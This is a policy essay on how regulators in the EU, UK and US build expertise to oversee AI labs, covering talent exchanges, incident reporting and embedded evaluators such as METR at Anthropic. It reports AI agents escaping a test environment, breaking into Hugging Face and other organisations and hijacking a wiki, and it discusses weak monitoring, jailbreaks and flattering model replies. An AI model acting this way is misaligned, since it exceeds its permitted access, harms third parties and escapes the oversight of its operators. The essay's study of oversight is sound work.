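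On 2 August 2026 the EU AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains the formal powers, and *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) adds the interviews and the reporting channel for employees. The last column of the table is inferred from the earlier cases.

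| Means | What the office can do | What it might learn about a lab's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand technical documents and answers to questions | Facts the lab keeps secret, if officials know what to ask |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model with outside experts and get access to source code | Faults in the model, but not why managers released it |
| Interviews | Question a company's staff during an investigation | Reasons and discarded theories that nobody wrote down |
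| Whistleblower Tool | Receive confidential reports from people who work with a company | Objections that managers never passed on |
| Measures (Article 93) | Require changes, restrict a model or have it withdrawn | Little directly, though the threat may produce fuller answers |

The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An employee at an AI lab who knew of a problem like the test pilot's slow response to MCAS could now report it directly to the Commission. Boeing's engineers had no comparable channel.

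The EU AI Office oversees models and, since 27 July, has also had sole oversight of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. This matters for operational judgement because many faults arise in the product around a model, such as in its routing software or standing instructions. So far, the office is mainly enforcing transparency rules and bans on certain practices for these systems, and neither requires a company to serve its model well.

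The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked the makers of systemic-risk models extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

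The EU AI Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents that summer. OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had already volunteered some documents, which the office judged insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

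The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) notes that nobody is sure how the exemption applies to a model that escapes from a closed test and attacks real systems. OpenAI said an unreleased model was chiefly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. But the attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model was already on sale in Europe.

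By late November the Commission was still trying to find out how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three campaign groups urged the EU to build the capacity to check companies' statements about matters such as computing power and test results. Reuel and colleagues had described much the same lack of capacity two years earlier.

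### What an incident report can convey

Makers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, together with possible corrective measures. A serious incident is one that causes death or serious harm to health, disrupts critical infrastructure, breaches laws that protect fundamental rights, or seriously harms property or the environment. Under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, a report should give the dates, the harm, the chain of events and an analysis of the root cause. The Code allows five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*.

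That report concerned OpenAI agents that took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with their own messages. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the episode met the legal definition of a serious incident, since it caused no obvious serious harm. The Code may have made it easier for OpenAI to report the episode anyway, because it states that reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing. A Commission spokesman said such reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about what they would do next.

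An official would learn from a good report of this kind what happened and how the company planned to prevent it from happening again, but much less about how engineers searched for the cause, partly because of the deadlines. Complaints about Claude jumped on 29 August 2025. Five days later, Anthropic's engineers had withdrawn one faulty change but had not yet corrected the routing. They had identified all three causes by 12 September, one day before a fifteen-day deadline would have expired. An early report would have been a more useful record of what the engineers believed at the time, but only if officials could compare it with a later one.

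Those faults would probably not have counted as serious incidents anyway. The threshold depends on harm, so it leaves out cases where engineers noticed a danger and stopped it in time, which may show their judgement at its best. The Code partly makes up for this. Under it, companies should consider near misses when they identify risks, and reassess their safety plans if near misses suggest the risks are no longer acceptable. The AI Office could use an information request to ask for those cases and the engineers' working notes, but it would then need someone who could tell a sensible false lead from a careless one.

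### Pay, clearance and unreleased models

The British institute is good evidence that targeted hiring can work. It recruited more than 100 technical people for a fraction of what the labs pay, and it has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model the company had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Wallich thinks the institute's record shows that people will accept lower pay for work they believe in.

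Sceptics can point out that there are few such people. Wallich himself says that far more people work on making AI more capable than on preventing catastrophes, and that the gap between capability and oversight is growing. Security clearance narrows the field further, because experts who have not lived in Britain for long may be unable to share what they know in classified settings. A recruit from a Californian lab might therefore not be allowed to brief the officials who most need the advice. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the AI Office in Brussels is still building the technical know-how it needs for enforcement.

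Better pay and faster clearance would ease these problems, but a government would still need access to learn about models that a lab has built since the recruits left it. Companies give the British institute early access voluntarily and could stop. The AI Office has a legal right to examine models, but that right is weakest before release, when a lab is still deciding what to do.

Britain has other reasons to stay on good terms with the labs. Alongside £120 million for the institute, the October package included plans for a new biosecurity laboratory, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The institute still published its unfavourable results on GPT-6 Astra that autumn. But it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is as frank about its other findings.

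## US talent exchanges: borrowing people from technology companies

Engineers who leave an AI lab for government gradually lose touch with the lab, and many others never apply because they do not want to leave permanently. A talent exchange could help with both problems by letting government and industry staff work temporarily in the other sector and then return to their employer. The United States has run such schemes since the early 2000s. They can bring in people who were working in industry only weeks earlier, but those people know they will return to a company that the government may need to regulate.

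### Three schemes

Congress created the Information Technology Exchange Program in the E-Government Act of 2002 so that agencies and companies could swap IT staff. According to PolicyRisk's *Federal IT Exchange Program*, small businesses had to account for at least a fifth of an agency's assignments each year. The Act let a company keep paying its employee during the assignment, but barred the employee from seeing trade secrets or other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to the company. The rule is sensible, but it would stop an engineer on loan from one AI lab from reading another lab's confidential files, even though that is one of the main tasks an AI regulator would want help with.

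The Defense Department has its own exchange powers. One scheme, for cyber and IT staff, was still active in June 2026, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*. Another covers a wider range of jobs, and an official who goes to a company under it must afterwards work for the government for twice as long as the assignment lasted.

The largest scheme is the US Tech Force, which the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) announced in December 2025. It aims to hire about 1,000 people a year. OPM named 29 partner companies at the launch, including OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Google Public Sector, the part of Google that sells to government. Anthropic was not among them. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force*, the partners can offer training, nominate their own employees and agree to consider Tech Force members for jobs afterwards.

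| Scheme | Who moves | Length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Exchange Program | IT staff, in both directions | 3 months to 1 year, with up to 1 more year | Usually the home employer |
| Defense Department's wider exchange | Staff in many jobs, in both directions | 3 months to 2 years, renewable up to 4 | Usually the home employer |
| US Tech Force | Mostly early-career recruits, plus managers from companies; into government only | 1 to 2 years | The agency that hires them |

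Most Tech Force members are early-career technologists who take a government job for two years and then decide whether to stay, not employees on loan from a company. Only the managers fit the usual idea of an exchange. Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) quotes an OPM spokesperson as saying that the government was recruiting more than 100 managers from partner companies. Employees nominated by a partner must take unpaid leave or resign, so their only salary comes from the government.

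### Five hundred engineers by November

OPM hoped to have its first full cohort of 1,000 at work by September 2026. As of May, agencies had hired roughly 200 people, but only 10 had started. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 60 had started by June and about 500 by 17 November. Kupor, OPM's director, said it was "going really well", and a spokesperson said the programme would reach its goal.

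The Tech Force had therefore reached half its target two months after the deadline. It has still brought in far more people than its recent predecessors. According to LawAI, the Biden administration's AI Talent Surge hired around 250 people in the year from October 2023, and the US Digital Corps, a fellowship for early-career technologists, had 70 people in its 2024 cohort.

Another predecessor, the Presidential Management Fellows programme, suggests one reason for the shortfall. Until the programme ended in 2025, OPM chose finalists and agencies decided whether to hire them. Over ten years, about half the finalists never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay OPM $8,000 for each finalist they hired, and hiring took so long that some finalists probably accepted other offers. The Tech Force divides the work in a similar way. OPM recruits and assesses the candidates, but each agency has to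 hire and onboard them and pay for them from its own budget.

Agencies also have trouble with the last steps of hiring. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, told a conference in June that even if the Tech Force brought her 300 people, her personnel office might need a month to finish the paperwork. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's security programme for cloud services, wrote in an August post that the legal preference for veterans had made it hard to hire Tech Force candidates. He was temporarily put on administrative leave because of the post.

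OPM has begun to tailor the scheme to particular agencies. NASA started its own version in March, and the Pentagon followed in June with War Force. In *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*, Graham (2026) describes War Force as part of the Tech Force. Kupor plans more of these agency versions. They may help agencies that know what skills they need, but they do not remove the delays in hiring.

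### Why it takes months to borrow an expert

A month before the Tech Force launch, the same institute published *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a study of how the government could bring in AI security experts during an emergency. LawAI interviewed people in government, industry, universities and non-profits, and examined the laws that govern agency hiring. It concluded that most of the relevant experts work outside government, and that in a crisis the government would need some of them within days or weeks. Even the faster hiring routes usually take three to six months.

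Each of those routes also has a legal limit. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets an agency share the cost of a borrowed expert with the expert's employer, but it excludes for-profit companies and therefore the leading AI labs. Agencies can appoint experts and consultants from companies, but those people may not do work that regular employees already do. Under Schedule A, the Tech Force's hiring authority, recruits can do a wider range of work, but agencies cannot share the cost of their pay with a company.

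Security clearance adds more time. A Secret-level clearance typically takes several months, and one for the most sensitive intelligence can take more than a year. In an emergency, much of the work would require clearances that only US citizens can get, which rules out a large share of the AI experts in the country. Past drug use may disqualify or discourage others. Agencies can grant interim clearances to let people start sooner, but they do so unevenly. LawAI suspects that agencies overestimate the risk that these people will fail the final check.

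The government also has trouble identifying qualified applicants. Personnel staff with no background in the subject assess candidates for 90 per cent of open federal positions, according to rebuilding.tech's *Reforming Federal Hiring for Tech Policy Talent*. They rely on applicants' ratings of their own skills and on how closely a CV matches the job description. In pilot schemes at two departments, specialists assessed the applicants instead. Among the applicants who reached hiring managers, the share who were qualified rose from zero to 52 per cent, and hiring took 63 per cent less time.

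Those pilot programs suggest that an agency needs some expertise before it can borrow more. The Federal Aviation Administration faced a similar problem when it relied on Boeing's engineers, because it had to know enough to tell which of them to trust. An AI regulator with no technical staff would have to trust a lab's judgement about which of its engineers to borrow.

Companies may also refuse to lend people when the government most needs them. One scenario in LawAI's study is an AI agent that escapes its constraints and spreads across networks. Eight months after the study appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The people who best understood those agents worked at OpenAI, which needed them for its own response.

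LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps, modelled partly on the military reserves. Its members would get security clearance in advance, train together regularly and have legal protection for their jobs when the government called them up. This would avoid much of the delay, and the training would help officials and engineers get to know one another before an emergency. The proposal does not settle whether a reservist from OpenAI should help investigate OpenAI. If the government called up reservists from a rival lab instead, OpenAI would have good reason to object to showing them its systems.

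### Keeping the shares

Technology companies give senior employees much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, only if they stay for a set time. US ethics law generally prohibits officials from taking pay for their government work from anyone but the government, so it was unclear whether someone on leave from a company could keep unvested shares.

Suppose an engineer has $3 million in shares that vest evenly over three years. If vesting stops during a two-year government assignment, the engineer goes without $2 million for at least that long, and loses it altogether if the company cancels the shares. Selling vested shares does not help, and people have little reason to rearrange their finances for a job that lasts a year. Other rules restrict what officials may do after they leave government, and LawAI points out that these could affect someone's career long after a brief assignment.

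In March 2026 the Justice Department removed part of the obstacle by issuing an opinion that in some circumstances lets people who join the government keep unvested shares and some other deferred pay from their old employer. Kevin Hennecken, an OPM adviser quoted by MeriTalk, called the opinion "a modest, but powerful step", partly because it binds the whole executive branch. According to Nextgov/FCW, it will probably matter most for the managers from partner companies, since early-career recruits have less to lose.

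Ethics specialists were sceptical. Cynthia Brown of Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, a watchdog group, asked why the government was replacing staff it already had with people who might "still be beholden to an outside employer". How serious that problem is depends on the work the newcomers do. An OpenAI engineer who held OpenAI shares could probably rebuild a Treasury payment system without much conflict of interest. But the same engineer would have a serious conflict in deciding whether OpenAI's next model was safe to release, and a nearly as serious one in judging Anthropic's, because a delay at Anthropic could help OpenAI.

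The opinion therefore makes it easier to borrow people for government software projects than for regulating AI labs. An engineer who wanted to help regulate labs would probably have to sell their shares, as the chair of Britain's AI Security Institute did with his stake in Anthropic, and could not sell unvested ones. But engineers who cannot take part in a decision about a lab can still teach the officials who make that decision.

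### Building software or teaching officials

The Tech Force is meant to improve the government's own technology, not to teach officials to judge AI labs. The projects it lists include introducing AI into agencies, developing applications, modernising data and providing digital services. At a later discussion hosted by OPM, agency leaders described Tech Force staff improving online services and replacing old systems. LawAI suggested that evaluating AI models would fit the programme well and might attract better candidates, since few other employers offer work that combines AI with national security.

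An engineer who builds an agency a better database may also teach the officials they work with how to plan a software project or recognise a bad contract. The officials will not learn how an AI lab decides that a model is ready for release, and the engineer usually does not know either. Early-career recruits will seldom have managed a large training run or debated whether to launch a model. The managers are more likely to have done so, but most of the 29 original partners do not train leading AI models, and a manager from Google Public Sector may never have worked with the people at Google who train them.

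Tech Force teams also report directly to the heads of agencies or their deputies. This gives them the authority to get things done, but LawAI worries that it could isolate them from the rest of the staff. If so, even a manager with years of experience at a lab might leave after two years without teaching anyone much.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department that tests the most capable models, has more use for lab engineers as teachers. Its budget was $15 million in July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. That was far less than the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, and less than a fifth of the $84 million a year that the Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated CAISI needed to carry out its part of President Trump's plan for AI. LawAI names CAISI among several government teams that have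 real expertise but are typically small and overstretched.

That shortage mattered in the summer of 2026. Amazon reported that people could jailbreak one of Anthropic's models (trick it into ignoring its safeguards), and the government eventually imposed export controls. Officials and companies had no agreed way to judge whether a jailbreak was serious enough to justify them. One person familiar with the events told Axios that a common scale for severity might have made the controls unnecessary. The government and the companies then had to negotiate the release of new models while still working out the rules.

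A few lab engineers on loan for a year could help write such a scale. They know that a jailbreak that works once in a thousand attempts and reveals something already in a textbook is less worrying than one that works every time and gives detailed instructions for an attack. They could write down some of this knowledge as definitions and examples. Officials would learn the rest by grading real cases with the engineers and working out why their grades differed. CAISI would keep the scale and the trained officials after the engineers returned to their companies.

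A lab's engineers might be tempted to define a serious jailbreak in a way that excludes their own models' weaknesses. CAISI could reduce this risk by borrowing engineers from several labs and leaving the final wording to its permanent staff. It could also test the scale on old cases without telling the engineers which company each case came from, although they might recognise their own.

Nobody has measured how much an official can learn from a borrowed engineer in a year or two, but the earlier cases give a rough idea. Glasgow's physicists learned to measure the sapphire crystals after three one-week visits, while American weapons designers thought a newcomer needed five years to become useful. Officials who already understand machine learning could probably learn within a year what to ask after a failure and which answers to doubt. They would be much less likely to learn to judge a training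 run as an engineer does, but a regulator needs that skill less.

The officials would also have to stay. About a quarter of the government's AI job listings dated from 2024 or later, according to Brookings' *How DOGE's modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption*. Many of the people who filled those jobs were still on probation when mass dismissals began in February 2025, which made them easy to remove. If an agency loses its permanent technical staff and then borrows replacements for two years, it will have no permanent staff to learn from the replacements.

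One remedy is to let some of the borrowed people stay. LawAI proposed letting Tech Force members who finish their term take permanent government jobs without competing against the general public, as Peace Corps volunteers already can. A November 2026 bill in the House of Representatives would give technology fellows a faster path to permanent jobs (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). Either change would do more to retain early-career recruits than managers, who have jobs and shares waiting for them.

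### Sending officials into companies

An exchange can also send officials to industry. The Food and Drug Administration has done this on a modest scale through its Experiential Learning Program, in which staff who review medical devices visit manufacturers, laboratories and hospitals. They see how people design, make and use the kinds of device they otherwise know mainly from applications. The agency treats the visits as training, not as inspections, which makes companies more willing to take part but also lets them choose what to show.

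NASA staff have been able to spend time at companies such as Boeing and Blue Origin, but Hennecken said in June that, as far as he knew, they stayed only a week or two. He wanted longer placements because people who are "really going to understand something in a deep way" need more time. He told FedScoop that the companies OPM had approached about NASA were keen on a two-way exchange. LawAI had recommended a two-way exchange for the Tech Force too, with existing officials spending a year or two at its partners.

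How much an official can learn about the way engineers handle failures depends heavily on the length of the stay. Suppose an AI lab has serious service faults at random, on average twice a year. The chance that at least one begins during a stay of t years is 1 − e⁻²ᵗ, which is about 7 per cent for a two-week visit and 86 per cent for a year. An official who visited Anthropic for a week in July 2025 would have seen the service working normally, while one who spent August and September with its engineers could have watched them look for the three faults in Claude, including the mistaken leads that the postmortem left out.

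Sending an official to a lab also avoids some of the problems of borrowing an engineer. The official keeps a government salary, owns no shares in the lab and returns to an agency that can use what they have learned. The agency chooses who goes, so it can send someone who already knows what its staff find hard to judge.

But NASA mostly buys from the companies that want to host its staff, whereas an AI regulator would send people to companies it might later fine or restrict. A lab would take a risk by letting a future investigator read its internal chat. It would probably want the official to promise not to use what they saw there in any later case, much as the drug agency separates its training visits from inspections. The official would still learn what kinds of records the lab keeps, and could ask for them by name in a later investigation.

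The official might also come to see things as the lab does. One of the New York Fed's bank examiners thought this had happened to colleagues within three weeks, and an official on a year's placement would work every day with only the lab's staff. This risk is greater for an exchange than for a resident inspector, who is sent to find fault. An agency could offset it by sending people in pairs, calling them back regularly to explain what they had learned, and giving them other work for a while after they returned.

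### Evidence on the revolving door

Movement between regulators and industry, often called the revolving door, has a bad reputation that only part of the research supports. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, summarises studies on both sides. Some found that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which suggests that officials need not be lenient to get a good job. The hope of such a job may also motivate officials to build expertise.

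Other research found that commissioners who later went to work in industry became more supportive of its interests during their last year in office. The two findings are compatible, because a commissioner might build a reputation for toughness over several years and then soften once they had a particular job in mind. Some commissioners may also have changed their minds first and looked for a job in industry afterwards.

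The second finding is more worrying for an exchange than for an ordinary career. The last year may be a fifth or less of a commissioner's time in office, but it is half of a two-year exchange and all of a one-year exchange. People on leave from a company also know from their first day where they will work next. But most of them have no power comparable to a commissioner's, and everyone can see which company they will return to.

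Campaigners are more concerned about what companies gain. The Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) argues that the industry uses such hiring to get weaker rules and lucrative contracts. The group also keeps a list of the people involved, *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026), first published in August. A list can show how common these moves are, but not whether the officials helped their future employers while in government.

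The Trump administration has its own examples. Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, praised the Tech Force at its launch as an "elite corps for the AI revolution". The following July, *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government* (Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley, 2026) reported that he was going back to Palantir, a data company that was one of the Tech Force's original partners.

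Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* suggests that such returns are fairly normal. It looked at 27 former chief AI officers, the officials who lead their agencies' use of AI, and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers rather than redirecting them. This is weak evidence against the idea that government technology posts are mainly a way into industry. But the sample is small, and these officials mostly managed how their own agencies used AI. A lab has much more to gain from the goodwill of an official who can delay its next model.

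von Knebel recommends several safeguards. Regulators should wait at least two years before they can work for a company they have overseen. Agencies should publish their substantive meetings with companies, including the topics, and set explicit goals for what each secondment should teach the permanent staff. They should also review afterwards who took part and what influence they had. The brief warns that borrowing expertise without building any inside the agency can leave a regulator more dependent on industry than before.

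Most of these would be easy to add to the Tech Force, but the two-year wait would make it impossible to borrow lab engineers as regulators, because they are meant to go straight back to their labs. An agency could avoid this by keeping them off their own employer's cases. They would not have overseen their employer, so they would be free to return, but the agency would lose their help with the lab they knew best. It could recover some of that help by having them use old cases from other companies to teach its permanent staff general methods, which the staff could then apply to the engineers' own lab.

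## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Embedded evaluators, unlike officials on a training placement, go into a lab to judge it and publish what they find. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving close internal access to staff from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models. The next month OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. Both companies admitted evaluators voluntarily, so each had the final say on the terms.

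Outsiders had tested the labs' models for years, but mostly without working inside the companies. OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies gave METR access to their best internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI, but each company approved which non-public information METR could disclose. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside the companies. Tests of a nearly finished model could not have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An evaluator who sees only the model also cannot judge the many risks that depend on a company's procedures and norms, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model and how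 staff respond to worrying behaviour.

### Who got in, and on what terms

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Sam Altman soon made a similar promise for OpenAI.

Anthropic gave six METR staff company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equivalent to those its own risk-assessment teams use, according to a Ukrainian news report that quotes the announcement (Syzov, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*). The company encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of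 model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) also names the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced four narrower projects. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of them from the evaluators' side. The table compares these with METR's arrangement with Anthropic.

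| Evaluator | People and time | What they can examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with ongoing access | Much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable; a separate rule covers conversations with staff |
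| Transluce at OpenAI | A team for six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models used only inside the company |

METR's first project at OpenAI is to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. METR will set its own priorities within the agreed access, and it has provisionally agreed with OpenAI to assess the company's monitoring as well. The fourth partner, Goodfire, studies the internal workings of models. It will publish some findings, but its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He welcomed the programme as a whole but thought it fell short of Altman's promise. Transluce likewise describes its own pilot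 as "not comparable" to an employee's access.

Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It will describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. If other evaluators do the same, an official could compare what different labs refused to show without reading any confidential documents.

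Neither METR nor Transluce takes a fee for this work. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. OpenAI will cover Transluce's computing costs and lend it equipment and desks. METR can afford to work unpaid because it has other funding. Its *Updates* record that it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. A smaller group without such donors might have to charge the company it was evaluating, as credit-rating agencies do.

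Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. OpenAI has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. It must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts. Cooling-off periods matter because an evaluator may hope to work for the lab later. The same conflict can affect whole organisations. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

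### The attestation rule

OpenAI has a separate rule for what evaluators hear from its employees. In the version Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research cannot publish information based on these conversations unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

OpenAI also controls which employees talk to evaluators, approving some in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack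 messages. She thought interviews were important because employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people it has not approved in advance, and can ask the company for a statement about things they learn informally.

The rule restricts what evaluators publish, but they can still act on what they hear. Suppose an evaluator had been at OpenAI in April 2025 and a staff member responsible for ChatGPT's tone had remarked that the new GPT-4o flattered people. The evaluator could not have published the remark, but she could have given the old and new versions the same prompts, counted the flattering replies and published the result as her own finding. She would have learned from the remark what to test, which is the kind of help Collins's laser builders and physicists got from visits.

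A remark about how the company made a decision is harder to confirm. If the same employee had said that managers knew of the testers' doubts and launched the update because users liked it, no experiment could have shown whether this was true. Meeting minutes might have, if they existed and OpenAI let the evaluator read them. Otherwise, the evaluator would have needed OpenAI to confirm an unflattering account of its own conduct.

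Hunches fit the rule worst. An engineer may sense that a monitoring system is missing something without being able to say what. OpenAI could attest that the engineer has this hunch but not that it is right, and the evaluator may not have the time or access to find out. A rule that requires proof therefore favours knowledge that is already recorded or easy to measure, which leaves out much operational judgement.

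There are good reasons for such a rule. Employees can be wrong, and about half the alarming signs in GPT-4.5's training turned out to be harmless. An evaluator who published every worry would often mislead people. Engineers may also speak more freely if they know a careless remark will not appear in a public report.

But to get an attestation, an evaluator has to tell the company what she heard. If only a few approved employees know about the subject, their managers may be able to guess who told her. Employees have another reason to be careful, since OpenAI has dismissed researchers accused of sharing confidential information with METR. The dismissals are disputed, but colleagues who know about them will probably check what they are allowed to say before they talk to an evaluator, and some will decide to say nothing.

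A less restrictive rule could protect the company almost as well. For example, an evaluator could report that four of the nine engineers she interviewed doubted a particular monitoring system, without naming them or presenting their doubt as a finding. Readers would know how common the concern was among those interviewed. OpenAI could publish its reply alongside the report.

### What inside access has changed

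The OpenAI pilots have barely begun, so most of the evidence comes from Anthropic. The first benefit there came from preparing records for METR, before METR had assessed anything. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models, which it had found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found a set that the search had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

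Short visits were also productive. In March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks examining some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents. Later that year, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks examining OpenAI's. In both cases the visitors found previously unknown weaknesses in the company's defences, so a few outsiders can add something even when the company's own engineers know the system much better.

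METR's view of the risk has changed as well. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk of catastrophe from its models' misalignment was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. But examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

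This is better evidence for showing outsiders confidential documents than for giving them employee-like access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, and METR had engaged them before Anthropic announced such access. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions.

METR's next assessment relied much more on inside access. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, because a lab has less time to notice problems when its models improve very quickly.

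METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. It estimated 1.9 from one index of test scores, but this ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it did the analysis. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Inside access gave METR better data, but METR still had to decide what the data meant, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

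Anthropic had said in its public August report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated from numbers in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. The public wording was accurate but didn't show how close the estimate was to two.

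The difference mattered because Anthropic has a threshold meant to give early warning of risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An official with only the public report would have had little reason to ask whether they had.

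Six months earlier, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same subject. METR criticised a staff survey for its sample size, wording and coarse questions. Such criticism mostly requires skill in reading and reasoning, and a well-trained official could have made some of the same points. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR could also give its own estimate.

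### Redacted evidence

The public cannot check much of that estimate. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November report, a much broader right than one limited to the set categories it announced in October. METR had begun work on the report two months before that announcement. The report is therefore a poor guide to how the narrower terms will work, and the next one should be a better test.

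Six weeks before the report came out, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra had worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack but was writing in a personal capacity. She thought that the science of losing control of AI was too immature for anyone to certify a lab as safe, and that companies' claims were too vague to verify. She therefore wanted evaluators mainly to produce new evidence and let others draw their own conclusions. She also argued that publishing evidence lets labs learn from one another, brings in scientists who do not profit from faster progress, and makes it easier to tell which evaluators are good and which are just friendly to the labs.

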